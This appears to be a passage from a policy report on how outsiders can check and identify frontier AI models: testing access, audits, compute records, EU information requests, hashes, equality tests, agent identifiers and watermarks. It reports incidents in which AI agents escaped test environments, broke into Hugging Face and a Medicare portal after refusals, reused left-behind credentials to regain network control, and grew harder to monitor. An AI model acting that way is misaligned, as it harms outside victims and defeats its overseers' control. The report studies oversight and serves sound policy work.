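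Testers often get little time. In their paper on outside testing, Charnock and colleagues note that the British institute and Apollo Research, an independent testing group, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. They sort testers' access into three levels:

- *Black-box* access lets a tester send the model requests and read its answers, sometimes with its written reasoning.
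- *Grey-box* access adds a limited view of the model's internal workings, such as the probabilities it assigns to each possible next word.
- *White-box* access lets the tester see everything inside the model and retrain it.

Retraining matters to the hospital because anyone who stole Corvid's weights could retrain it too. A tester with black-box access can measure how often Corvid refuses to help with an attack, but not how quickly somebody could train the refusals away. Charnock and colleagues suggest black-box access for minor updates and white-box access for models that are far more capable than their predecessors. They acknowledge that deeper access makes leaks more likely and takes up the developer's staff time, but think precautions from other industries, such as temporary accounts and secure reading rooms, can deal with most of these problems. The EU's code of practice for developers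 requires "appropriate" access but does not define "appropriate".

Even a well-equipped tester may not be able to show that a developer's figure is wrong. Suppose the British institute attacks 20 similar servers with Corvid and breaks into 12, while the developer broke into 7. If both teams were measuring the same ability, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 15 percent of the time. The institute would need to test many more servers to tell whether the gap was due to chance. Even then, a higher score might only mean that the institute had used better prompts or tools.

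Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR, the nonprofit that compared companies' safety frameworks, test internal models, read the models' reasoning and examine unpublished evidence for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The report covers the risk that AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, deliberately cause harm inside the company that runs them. METR gave each company a private report. The companies had no editorial control over the public version, though they could decide which of their unpublished evidence appeared in it.

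The public version is less useful to a hospital choosing between suppliers, because METR tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR stands by its conclusions but wants clearer standards for what companies must disclose to an assessor and to the public. METR also relies on the companies' goodwill. It acknowledges on its *Featured Research* page that companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to their models and let it use them for free. A developer that disliked a report could decline to take part next time.

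Outside testing can cause harm. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages des agents* reports that Irregular, a security laboratory, misconfigured a cyber test it was running for Anthropic. The test was supposed to be a simulation, but Claude had real internet access and got into the systems of three organisations.

### Auditors and who pays them

From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year. Auditors can see internal records that testers don't, such as who approved a release and whether the promised safeguards were running. But the audit is a compliance check, so it would establish whether Corvid 2's developer followed its own framework, not how dangerous the model is. In a case like GPT-5.3-Codex, the auditor would first have to decide what the framework meant. There are no findings yet because the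 first audits are more than a year away.

The developer will presumably choose and pay its auditor, as companies do with their accounts. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a field experiment that tested an alternative in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. The researchers assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others recheck a sample of their readings. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment made several changes at once, so it can't show how much the payment alone contributed. Illinois could still adopt all of them for a handful of AI companies at modest cost.

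The European Union is trying to judge evaluators' independence directly. At a workshop in July 2026, the AI Office presented a system for scoring outside evaluators on their qualifications and their freedom from a developer's financial, managerial or operational influence. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports that evaluation experts from 19 organisations attended and that the proposal drew praise and some concerns. Many of the people best able to test Corvid have worked for its developer or its rivals, so strict scoring might leave few evaluators to choose from.

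### Evaluators inside the company

An *embedded* evaluator works inside the company for an extended period without being its employee. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, for a workshop in January 2027, describes employee-like access to internal models, systems, staff and documents. An embedded evaluator can check a report's correctness by watching a test as it happens. They might also hear engineers mention a model that appears in no filing. This is therefore the only one of these checks with a fair chance of noticing omissions as well as errors.

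The evidence is still limited. The clearest published result comes from David Rein's three weeks at Anthropic, which covered only one part of the company. The European Commission has yet to settle what embedded evaluators may publish, when a developer may redact or delay their findings, and whether individual evaluators should rotate. Rotation would help because evaluators who share an office with a developer's staff for a year tend to see them as colleagues. It is also unsettled who should pay the evaluators.

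### Cloud, power and chip records

A large training run leaves records at other companies, and outsiders can use these as the second list. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies check the identity of their foreign customers and report any who trained a large model that could help with cyber attacks. A second proposal, in September 2024, would have made developers and the owners of large computing clusters report to the department every quarter.

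The department had not finalised either rule by January 2025, when President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order behind the reporting duties. The identity checks came from an older order, but they would record only who rents the machines. Even if adopted, the first proposal would not have covered an American developer that rented from an American cloud company.

Electricity and chip records are less specific. Running at half their peak speed, 12,000 Nvidia H100 chips could pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations in about 20 days. With their servers and cooling, they draw roughly 17 megawatts, about as much as 14,000 American homes. An electricity company would notice a new customer of that size but could not tell whether the chips were training a model or answering customers' questions. In a 500-megawatt data centre, the same chips would account for only about 3 percent of the load.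 Sales records show who first bought chips, but the buyer may rent them out or resell them. A register of owners would therefore give officials a list of companies to question.

### A run that a cloud record exposes, and one it misses

Suppose that the EU required cloud companies to report any customer whose rental could exceed 10^25 operations. An invented developer, Tarn, rents 12,000 H100s from one cloud company for 50 days. At the chips' peak speed, the rental could provide

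12,000 × 50 × 86,400 × (989 × 10^12) ≈ 5.1 × 10^25 operations,

where 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. The cloud company reports the rental. The AI Office looks for a notification from Tarn and finds none.

Tarn might reply that its chips ran slowly, but they would have had to average less than a fifth of their peak speed to stay below the threshold. It might also say that it used the chips to serve customers. The cloud company's logs could show whether that is true without revealing any of Tarn's data, because chips that train one model together stay busy day and night and constantly exchange data, whereas customer use usually falls at night. If the logs fit training, the AI Office has found an unreported run, but it still knows nothing about what the model can do.

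Now suppose that Tarn rents the same capacity from six cloud companies.

| | One cloud company | Each of six cloud companies |
|---|---|---|
| Chips rented | 12,000 | 2,000 |
| Days | 50 | 50 |
| Operations at peak speed | 5.1 × 10^25 | 8.5 × 10^24 |
| Operations at half speed | 2.6 × 10^25 | 4.3 × 10^24 |
| Report required? | Yes | No |

None of the six cloud companies has to report, although Tarn's total is the same. Connections between companies are much slower than those inside a data centre, so to split the run Tarn would need training methods that exchange data less often. If the reporting threshold were lower, a single office would detect the run by adding up the reports for each customer, unless Tarn rented through six shell companies. If Tarn owned its chips, as some of the largest developers do, no cloud company would see the run.

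Cloud records would also be little help in spotting the small model that a rival distils from Corvid. Generating its examples and training on them would take about 290,000 chip-hours, or 24 days on 500 chips, and many of a cloud company's ordinary customers use that much.

### Employees, victims and scientists

People inside a company know about models that appear in no outside record. California's SB 53 forbids developers from retaliating against employees who manage the risk of critical safety incidents and who report certain dangers. An engineer with other duties who found a hidden model would have to rely on more general whistleblower law. SB 53 also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the EU's AI Office has launched its own whistleblower tool.

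Whistleblowers are more likely to expose a hidden model than a hidden test result, because more people know about the model. If each person who knows has a 2 percent chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is 55 percent for a model known to 40 people and 6 percent for a test result known to three (1 − 0.98^n, where n is the number of people who know). These figures are only a rough guide because they assume each person decides independently, and people who share a secret influence one another.

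Victims can report too. If the hospital and two others each tell DIGIT in the same week about the same odd traffic at their login servers, and no developer has reported an incident, DIGIT has reason to think a report is missing. It would not know which developer should have reported, and it might never notice the pattern, since it does not have to review reports from the public.

The EU's scientific panel has 60 experts, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The panel can alert the Commission, and under Article 91 of the AI Act (reproduced by Better Regulation) it can also ask the Commission to demand information from a developer if the panel needs that information for its work. A panel member who found that a small model on public sale was remarkably good at breaking into servers could use this route to ask how its developer had trained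 it, but the panel has to know that a model exists before it can ask about it.

### Europe's first requests for information

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and used them within the month. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls informal talks with developers the Commission's "first tool of choice" and reserves the formal powers for cases where talks are not enough.

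Mondaq dates the AI Office's first requests to 29 August, while Mätzler, whose firm represents developers before the AI Office, dates them to 24 August. The later date cannot be right, because Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August that the first requests had already gone out. The AI Office therefore sent them on 24 August. The error may come from a LinkedIn post by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, which The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) places on the weekend of 29 and 30 August.

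The Commission sent one group of requests, about safety and security, to developers of some of the most advanced models. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), it asked how the companies protect their models from theft by people or other AI systems, what access they give outside evaluators, what they do about the evaluators' recommendations, and how they monitor the use of a model after release. The Commission left out some developers because it had already been in close contact with them.

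The other group of requests concerned training data and copyright. According to Mondaq, these requests went to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training data and had not joined the informal talks. Borak gives more than 30 as the figure for all the requests, so the exact split between the groups is uncertain. The recipients were in the United States, Europe and Asia, and Arab48 reports that some were Chinese.

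For the second group, the AI Office was checking whether the reports were complete, and anyone can see when a document is missing. Most of the security questions concern whether what a developer reported is correct. For example, if a developer has told the AI Office that outside evaluators test its models, the Office can now ask what those evaluators were allowed to see.

The letters were titled "Simple request for information", which could mislead a company about whether it had to answer. In EU competition law, a company may decline to answer a simple request, though the Commission can fine it for a misleading answer. Mondaq describes the same rule for certain AI systems under the AI Office's supervision, but not for general-purpose models. A developer of a general-purpose model that ignores a request, or answers it incompletely, risks the 3 percent fine. Pisonero Hernández reported in *40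 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that Virkkunen had said in advance that answering would become mandatory from August.

If the answers are insufficient, the European Commission can evaluate the model itself, as its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out. The Commission may demand all the access that the developer's own employees have, including access to the weights, the source code and the machines that run the model. It may require the developer to switch off logging so the developer cannot see which tests the Commission runs. It may also appoint outside experts, after considering any contracts they have had with developers in at least the previous 12 months. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market on preliminary evidence of a violation.

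On paper, these powers over Corvid are stronger than any other outsider's, but using them takes people and equipment. Only 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety when Pisonero Hernández counted them. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), in September the Commission was still building secure environments for testing models.

### What the Commission had learned by December

Virkkunen said in November that the companies had answered the August requests and that the AI Office was analysing their replies. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that on 6 November the Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about incidents in which their models had escaped test environments. It asked how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) adds that the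 Office asked what the companies had changed as a result, and about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

Both companies had reported incidents, as the law requires, but the Commission still had no overall picture. Virkkunen told ECO that it had learned of some cases from the press, and that companies do not always know what their agents are doing. An honest developer's reports can therefore be accurate but incomplete, leaving out an attack by its own model. Fines and whistleblowers do little about an incident that nobody in the company has noticed, so better monitoring and reports from victims are needed.

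KultureGeek dates the two companies' replies to 24 November. In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources who said the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The companies may argue that the incidents happened during research, for which the Act has exemptions. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

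The Commission had published none of the replies, so the hospital had learned nothing directly from them. An open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, argues that the most demanding duties still depend on what developers report about themselves. It asks the EU to build the capacity to verify compute figures and test results.

### Developers and states out of reach

The AI Act covers any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, so Chinese companies could receive the August requests. A developer with no customers or property in Europe has little to lose by ignoring a request. The Commission could bar its model from the market, but it could not recover weights that people had already downloaded. Outsiders can at least test a model themselves if its weights are available to download. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*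 lists an evaluation of models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen that was done without the companies' participation. If a foreign developer keeps its model in-house, outsiders have neither a report to check nor a model to test.

Models that states build for themselves are even harder for outsiders to check. The AI Act excludes military uses, as the AI Office's director acknowledged in Agence Europe's *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models*. If an army or an intelligence agency built its own version of Corvid to break into foreign networks, it would not have to notify the Commission, and the Commission would have no right to inspect the model. Nuclear inspection has a similar gap. The five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises decide which of their facilities to open to inspectors, and they keep inspectors out of their weapons programmes.

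## Matching a record to a running system

An inspector starts from a developer and checks what it has filed, whereas a hospital under attack starts from the activity and has to work out which system is behind it. If the hospital's login server records several hundred unusual requests from one network address, the security team may want to know whether Corvid is sending them. A register can list Corvid's developer, or even Corvid itself, but neither name appears in the server's log.

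Other outsiders encounter a customer account or a piece of text. In 2026 OpenAI's agents used wiki sites as message boards, and the sites' maintainers would have seen only strange edits. OpenAI acknowledged the activity after a press report, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026).

### From a network address to a name

In the simplest case, a criminal rents a machine from a cloud company and uses it to run a program that gets its instructions from Corvid through the developer's paid service. Linking the hospital's log to a description of the model then requires four other records, held by three organisations.

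| The investigator has | Who holds the next record | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| A network address and a time | The cloud company that owns the address | The customer who rented the machine |
| The rented machine | The cloud company, usually under a court order | The access key that the program used for Corvid's service |
| The access key | Corvid's developer | The account, and the version of the model that answered |
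| The model version | The authority that keeps the register | The model's filed description |

The register comes last, so the developer has already named the model by the time anyone can use it. The team could still learn from the entry what Corvid can do, which matters if the attack is continuing. But criminals can stop the tracing much earlier. If they relay their requests through a hacked machine, the network address leads to another victim, and if they run stolen weights on their own computers, there is no access key to find.

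A developer can search faster in the other direction if it keeps full logs of what its models do. It can look for the hospital's address in those logs, but only once it knows there is something to look for.

### What counts as the same model

A register also needs a rule for which versions of a model share an entry, because one name can cover many of them. OpenAI recounts in its technical report on the Hugging Face break-in that by 23 July staff had reported shutting down all work with the family of internal models involved. They then found another *checkpoint*, a copy of the weights saved during training, that they had missed, and shut it down on 29 July.

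OpenAI also describes another internal model from the same family as distinct from Astra because their later training differed. An outsider might reasonably have called them two versions of one model. A model's behaviour can also change while its weights stay the same. In a test after the incident, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual standing instructions and surrounding software.

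A sensible rule would require a new entry when outsiders need to prepare differently. The table applies that rule to Corvid.

| Change to Corvid | Effect | Record needed |
|---|---|---|
| Routine update by the developer | Abilities may rise or fall a little | New version under the same entry; a new entry if the capability level changes |
| Fine-tuning by another company | Can cheaply remove refusals or add a skill | New entry, linked to Corvid's, if it does either |
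| Compression | Usually a little weaker, but runs on cheaper machines | New version under the same entry |
| Distillation | A different, smaller model with much of Corvid's skill | New entry that names Corvid as its source |
| Change of safeguards | Same underlying ability, easier or harder to misuse | Updated safeguards field, with a public notice if they are weaker |

The most common form of compression, *quantisation*, stores each parameter in fewer bits. If Corvid has 200 billion parameters in total, its weights take up about 400 gigabytes at 16 bits each and 100 gigabytes at 4 bits. The compressed version fits on two 80-gigabyte chips, while the uncompressed version needs at least six, so more thieves could afford to run the compressed one.

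The rule in the table is stricter than current law in New York and the EU, where a company that removed Corvid's refusals with a small amount of training would probably not have to file anything new.

### Hashes of the weights

A *cryptographic hash* is a short string that a program calculates from a file. With SHA-256, a common method, the chance that a different file would produce the same string by accident is about 1 in 10^77. Corvid's developer could submit the hash of its weights without revealing anything about them. If police later seized a criminal's server, they could calculate the hash of the weights on it, and if the two hashes matched, the file would almost certainly be Corvid.

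A hash mismatch proves very little, because changing a single parameter, compressing the model or saving it in another format changes the whole hash. A thief who knows about the hash can defeat the check in minutes. The check also requires the model file, so either the operator has to cooperate or the police have to seize the machine. It works best for open-weight models, because users can confirm that the file they downloaded is the one the developer released.

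### Questioning the service

An outsider who can't see a model's weights may still be able to test the model by sending it prompts. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a test for customers who rent a well-known model from another company and want to know whether they are getting that model. The customer sends the same prompts many times to the service and to a genuine copy. A model chooses its words partly at random, so two answers from the same model usually differ, and the test checks whether answers from different sources differ more than answers from the same source do.

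To measure how similar two answers to one prompt are, the customer counts the positions at which both have the same token, then calculates

D = R + S − 2B.

R is the average similarity between two genuine answers, S is the average between two of the service's answers, and B is the average between a genuine answer and one of the service's. D is R + S − 2B, and it should be close to zero if both sources run the same model. Suppose that, out of 50 positions, R and S are both 12 matches and B is 9. Then D = 12 + 12 − 18 = 6. To test whether chance could explain this, the customer shuffles all the answers into two random piles, recalculates D, and repeats this 1,000 times. If only 20 of the shuffles give 6 or more, chance is an unlikely explanation, and the customer can conclude that the service is running a different model.

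With 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test detected compressed or watermarked versions 77.4 percent of the time in the median case, at a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. Gao and colleagues then checked 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, for less than a dollar each, and flagged 11. If all 31 had been genuine, that rate would have produced only one or two false alarms (31 × 0.05 ≈ 1.6).

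The test is less reliable for the changes that would worry the hospital most. It detected a single round of fine-tuning on 1,000 examples more than half the time, so a lightly retrained Corvid could easily pass. The test also doesn't show whether a difference makes a model more dangerous. A service might fail because its operator compressed the model to save money.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the same test to three unofficial resellers of commercial models. At one, the models sold as GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini gave detectably different answers from the official versions on mathematics and science questions. According to the study, passing the test does not prove that a reseller is honest, because the test covers only the answers sampled. A dishonest reseller could also recognise an auditor's prompts and send those to the genuine model.

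The study also used LLMmap, a tool that sends a few chosen questions to a model and compares the answers with a library of known models. Pasquini and colleagues (2024) reported that it could identify 42 model versions with over 95 percent accuracy using eight questions. LLMmap can therefore suggest which model a service is running, whereas an equality test can only confirm or reject a guess. But a model that a developer keeps in-house won't be in the library.

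Neither method needs the operator's cooperation, but both need a service that answers prompts. The hospital can't use them to identify the system attacking its server, because it has no way to send that system 250 prompts.

### Tests of descent

If a small company sells a programming assistant that seems suspiciously good at breaking into servers, the hospital's team may want to know whether it descends from Corvid. Related models tend to give similar answers, so a close match between the assistant's answers and Corvid's would be useful evidence of descent. The same similarity makes it harder to notice when one related model is swapped for another. Gao and colleagues' test always caught a swap between models from different families, but it caught swaps between some Llama models only about 75 percent of the time.

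Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena used it in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025), checking whether two models' answers were more alike than those of unrelated models. On collections of more than 600 models, 90 to 95 percent of the pairs they flagged were related, and they found 80 to 90 percent of the related pairs. The largest models they tested had 4 billion parameters, a small fraction of Corvid's size. They also designed the test for models adapted from another model's weights. A distilled model copies only Corvid's answers, so it may be harder to recognise.

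As with tests for danger, false alarms can outnumber correct flags when the target is rare. Suppose that five of 500 assistants on sale descend from Corvid, and a test catches 85 percent of descendants but wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. It would flag about four descendants and five unrelated models, which would justify questioning the sellers but not accusing them. Investigators can run such a test without the seller's cooperation. If they have both models' weights, they can compare them directly, since brief fine-tuning usually changes weights only slightly.

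### Identifiers carried by agents

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes giving each running instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, its own identifier, much as each Boeing 747 has its own registration. Suppose an insurer's agent, running on Corvid, asks the hospital's server for a patient's appointment times. The agent presents its identifier, and the hospital's software looks up the insurer, the model and the version. This is the only one of these methods that could connect live traffic directly to a register entry.

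The identifier has to be usable outside the company that issued it. The insurer may know its agent as number 4417, but the hospital can't identify the agent from that number. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes such local identifiers from global ones that work anywhere on the internet. It recommends a way to map between the two, so that the agent's home system can confirm that the agent exists.

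*AICID* (2026) describes a working prototype that gives each AI system contributing to scientific papers a public record. The record lists the system's identifier, name, type, base model and version, human operator, and the works it contributed to. It does not include proof that the system runs the listed base model, so a suspicious journal would still need something like an equality test.

Identifiers depend on cooperation. Developers and the companies that deploy agents have to set up the system together, and the deployers attach the identifiers (*Visibility into AI Agents*, 2024). A criminal would leave the identifier off, or might steal someone else's, a risk described in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025). The hospital could refuse every visitor without an identifier, but that would shut out patients' browsers and much other ordinary software, which the same paper says may be infeasible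 to include. Identifiers are therefore most useful for agents whose operators mean no harm, including agents that do something their operators never intended.

### Marks on AI-made content

Since 2 August 2026, EU rules have required machine-readable marks on content that AI has made or edited. More than 180 organisations have signed the voluntary code of practice on how to comply, according to Help Net Security.

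One way to mark text is with a *watermark*, a statistical pattern in the choice of words. In a scheme that Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, the model favours a secret, constantly changing part of its vocabulary, and a detector with access to the secret counts how many tokens come from that part. If it is half the vocabulary, 100 tokens of unmarked text should contain about 50 favoured ones, with a standard deviation of 5. A passage with 70 is four standard deviations above the average, a level that unmarked text would reach only about three times in 100,000.

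The operator has to add the mark, and anyone can weaken it by rewriting the text. The EU's marks also show only that AI was involved, not which model. A developer could give each of its models a different secret pattern so that a detector could tell them apart, but the rules are meant only to make artificial content detectable. A mark might help the hospital recognise a fake email from "the IT department" as machine-written, but it would not help with odd requests to the login server, which contain hardly any text.

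| Method | Only traffic in a log | A service the team can question | A seized machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash | No | No, unless the operator supplies the weights | Yes, if nobody has altered them |
| Equality test | No | Yes, with a genuine copy to compare | Yes, with a genuine copy to compare |
| Test of descent | No | Yes, with some errors | Yes, more reliably |
| Agent identifier | Yes, if the agent carries one | Yes, if the operator attaches one | Perhaps, from stored records |
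| EU mark | Rarely | Shows that AI made the content | Shows that AI made any marked files |

An organisation that has just been attacked is usually in the situation described in the first column, where most of the methods fail. Hugging Face was in this situation in July 2026.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, drawing on more than 17,000 recorded events. By then the company had worked out what the agents did and roughly what kind of software directed them, but not which model they ran on. It thought the model might have been a hosted one that somebody had tricked into ignoring its safeguards, or an open-weight one with no restrictions.

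Neither was right. OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that the agents had run on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, and that both had been made to refuse fewer requests for an in-house test. A week later, it described the unreleased model as a research prototype it had never meant to release.

The companies made the match using ordinary evidence of the kind that would also identify a human intruder, not any of the methods in the table. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, an alert about unusual activity in OpenAI's research network led it to investigate. On 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its own investigation had found the same account and the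 name of an OpenAI server. In August the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 counterparts complained to OpenAI that it had recognised its own agents only after the victim detected and reported the intrusion.

A register entry would have helped very little in identifying the models involved. OpenAI was already known to build powerful models, and an entry for GPT-5.6 Sol would have added one more candidate to a long list. The prototype caused most of the damage, but it had no public name, and California's law did not require a model report for a model used only in-house. Even a compute figure might not have distinguished the two models, since OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the prototype as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol.

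A confidential list of the server names and network addresses that each developer uses for testing would have been more useful. If Hugging Face had OpenAI's server name by 16 July, an official with such a list could have linked it to OpenAI four days earlier. Hugging Face had already contained the attack by then, but OpenAI might have used the extra four days to remove access codes that the earlier agents had left behind. On 19 July, agents running on another internal model found those codes and used them to regain control of part of OpenAI's network.

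An agent identifier would probably have failed. OpenAI could have attached one where the agents' traffic normally left its network, but these agents got out by another route and then worked through other people's accounts and machines. A watermark in their commands might have remained intact. But a model has few word choices when it writes a short command, so the command can carry little of the watermark's statistical pattern.

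### The Medicare files

In the Australian case, nobody outside OpenAI noticed anything. On 18 June an internal agent with a research task about public spending on medicines opened non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered this on 11 August and emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* puts the delay at 84 days. OpenAI did not know about the access for the first 54 of them, and it attributed the other 30 to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. (The total runs from an American date to an Australian one. By Australian time, it was 83 days.)

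The email then sat in a public inbox for security tips for almost 36 hours before staff saw it, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament. The article reports that the prime minister's office heard of the incident after nine days. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would also examine why government systems had failed to detect the access, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

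A register would not have shortened the 84 days, because nobody looks up a model before suspecting that one is involved. It also would not have helped the developer reach the right officials, since registers list contacts so that officials can reach developers. A list of emergency contacts at government agencies could have saved most of the nine days after the email.

An agent identifier might have helped much more here than at Hugging Face. The task involved looking for information online, so OpenAI apparently expected the agent to visit outside websites and could have attached an identifier to its requests. The portal repeatedly refused the agent before the agent found another way in. If the portal had read the identifier and automatically reported those refusals to OpenAI, the company could have learned of them in June. Other agencies could have searched their own logs for the same identifier.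 TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government wishing it the ‘best’* reports that OpenAI's agents had also gained unauthorised access to a Victorian health reporting system and a fire-history service in New South Wales.

Identifiers might also have helped settle a dispute over whether this was a hack. *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* (Martin, 2026) reports that archived code from the portal directed visitors to an address that required no login, so the agent may have gone where the site sent it. OpenAI's email to Services Australia suggests something more serious, since it describes a model that found a way to make the server carry out instructions. Neither side had released the agent's activity logs when Martin wrote in late September. If each request had carried an identifier, investigators could have separated the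 agent's requests from other visitors' and checked which account was right.

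## What third parties can do with the information

Suppose the hospital's team has read a candid label for Corvid and believes it. The team still has to get approval for a new login server from a finance committee that meets twice a year, then find a weekend when doctors can do without remote access.

### When disclosure changes what people do

For their book *Full Disclosure* (2007), Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil studied disclosure rules in many fields, from car safety ratings to school report cards. They concluded that a rule works when people use the information in a decision they already make, and the organisation that disclosed it notices the change in their choices and responds. For example, a label on an AI model can change a hospital's budget if it arrives before the budget meeting, but will probably be ignored if it arrives a month later.

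The hospital can make itself safer by replacing its server, even if Corvid's developer never hears about it. The label is less likely to make Corvid itself safer, because the hospital isn't a customer.

The best-known evidence comes from Los Angeles County, which in January 1998 began giving restaurants hygiene grades to display near the entrance. Some cities in the county made display compulsory, while others left it to the restaurants. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie, 2003) compared inspection scores and revenue under the different rules, and compared hospital admissions for food-related illness with those in the rest of California. Inspection scores rose, and admissions fell by about 20 percent. Revenue rose by about 5.7 percent at restaurants graded A and fell by about 1 percent at those graded C.

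It is now unclear whether the grades caused any of the fall in hospital admissions. Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader re-examined the fall with more data in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019). The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had struck Southern California shortly before grading began, so illness was likely to fall afterwards anyway. Other Southern California counties, which had not changed their grading, showed the same apparent benefit. This criticism doesn't apply to the revenue figures, so diners probably did react to the grades.

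Restaurant grades also had advantages that an AI label lacks. Customers see the card when choosing where to eat and can usually go to another restaurant nearby, whereas a hospital can't choose which AI model attacks it.

Warnings can also become so common that people stop reading them. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues, found that clinicians overrode between 49 and 96 percent of alerts. A study of alert fatigue by Ancker and colleagues (2017) found that clinicians became 30 percent less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one they received during a patient's visit. At that rate, a clinician who gets five reminders is about a quarter as likely to accept one as a clinician who gets only one (0.7^4 ≈ 0.24). Some overrides are medically justified, and complicated patients trigger more reminders,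 so fatigue may not explain the whole drop. Still, if a scale rated every new model "severe", people would probably soon stop reading the ratings.

### Eight recipients and their decisions

The last column of the table is a judgement about the duties described in earlier sections, including those that begin in January 2027.

| Recipient | Decision it could change | Detail needed | Lead time needed | Do present duties supply it? |
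|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulators and emergency services | Whether to question a developer or warn the public | Which model, what it can do, who is exposed | Hours or days | Partly; New York's incident form need not name the model |
| Defenders of critical networks | What to patch, replace or disconnect | Products at risk and temporary protections | Weeks or months before release | A general warning at best, often on release day |
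| Cloud hosts and platforms | Whether to suspend a customer or remove a file | Hashes, account names, network addresses | Hours | No |
| Businesses that build on a model | Which model to buy and what to let it control | Tests of the version on sale, known failures | Before signing a contract | Partly, through EU documentation and model reports |
| Insurers | Price, exclusions and conditions of cover | How often attacks will succeed, and how many clients share a weakness | Before the yearly renewal | No |
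| Firms that synthesise DNA | Which orders to examine or refuse | Which screening checks the model can help a customer evade | Weeks before release | Rarely, and without the method |
| Researchers and watchdogs | What to test, and when to complain | Exact version, test conditions, full results | Weeks | Partly |
| Other governments | Whether to stockpile, warn, negotiate or restrict trade | Severity, and how soon others will match it | Months | Public reports only, except that the EU can demand more |

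Regulators come closest to having what they need, and New York's regulator, DIGIT, may have help issuing warnings. The local radio station WRFA reports that the state's emergency services division has helped set up the RAISE Act. The division would be a natural partner for DIGIT when a report is urgent, although the Act doesn't require DIGIT to contact it.

Businesses already decide which AI models to buy, and disclosures could inform that decision. McKernon and colleagues would require companies to check that a frontier model is registered before they use it, and would rely on this check more than on fines to make developers register. This is a neat way to make disclosure part of the purchase, though registration alone wouldn't reveal whether a model has a dangerous ability.

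Insurers need numbers that labels don't contain. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 hospitals, each with a 2 percent yearly chance of a break-in that costs 2 million dollars. It expects to pay 40 million dollars a year, or 40,000 per hospital. If models like Corvid raise the chance to 3 percent, the insurer can charge 60,000. The greater danger is that 200 of the hospitals use the same login product and attackers exploit it to break into all of them, causing 400 million dollars in losses in one week. To price that risk, the insurer has to know what Corvid can do and also what software its clients run, which only the clients can tell it.

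### From finder to defender

Several of these recipients need a private warning, and *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien et al., 2024) proposes a way to deliver one. The proposal adapts a custom from software security to AI capabilities that could help attackers or defenders. Under that custom, someone who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately and allows time for a fix before publishing.

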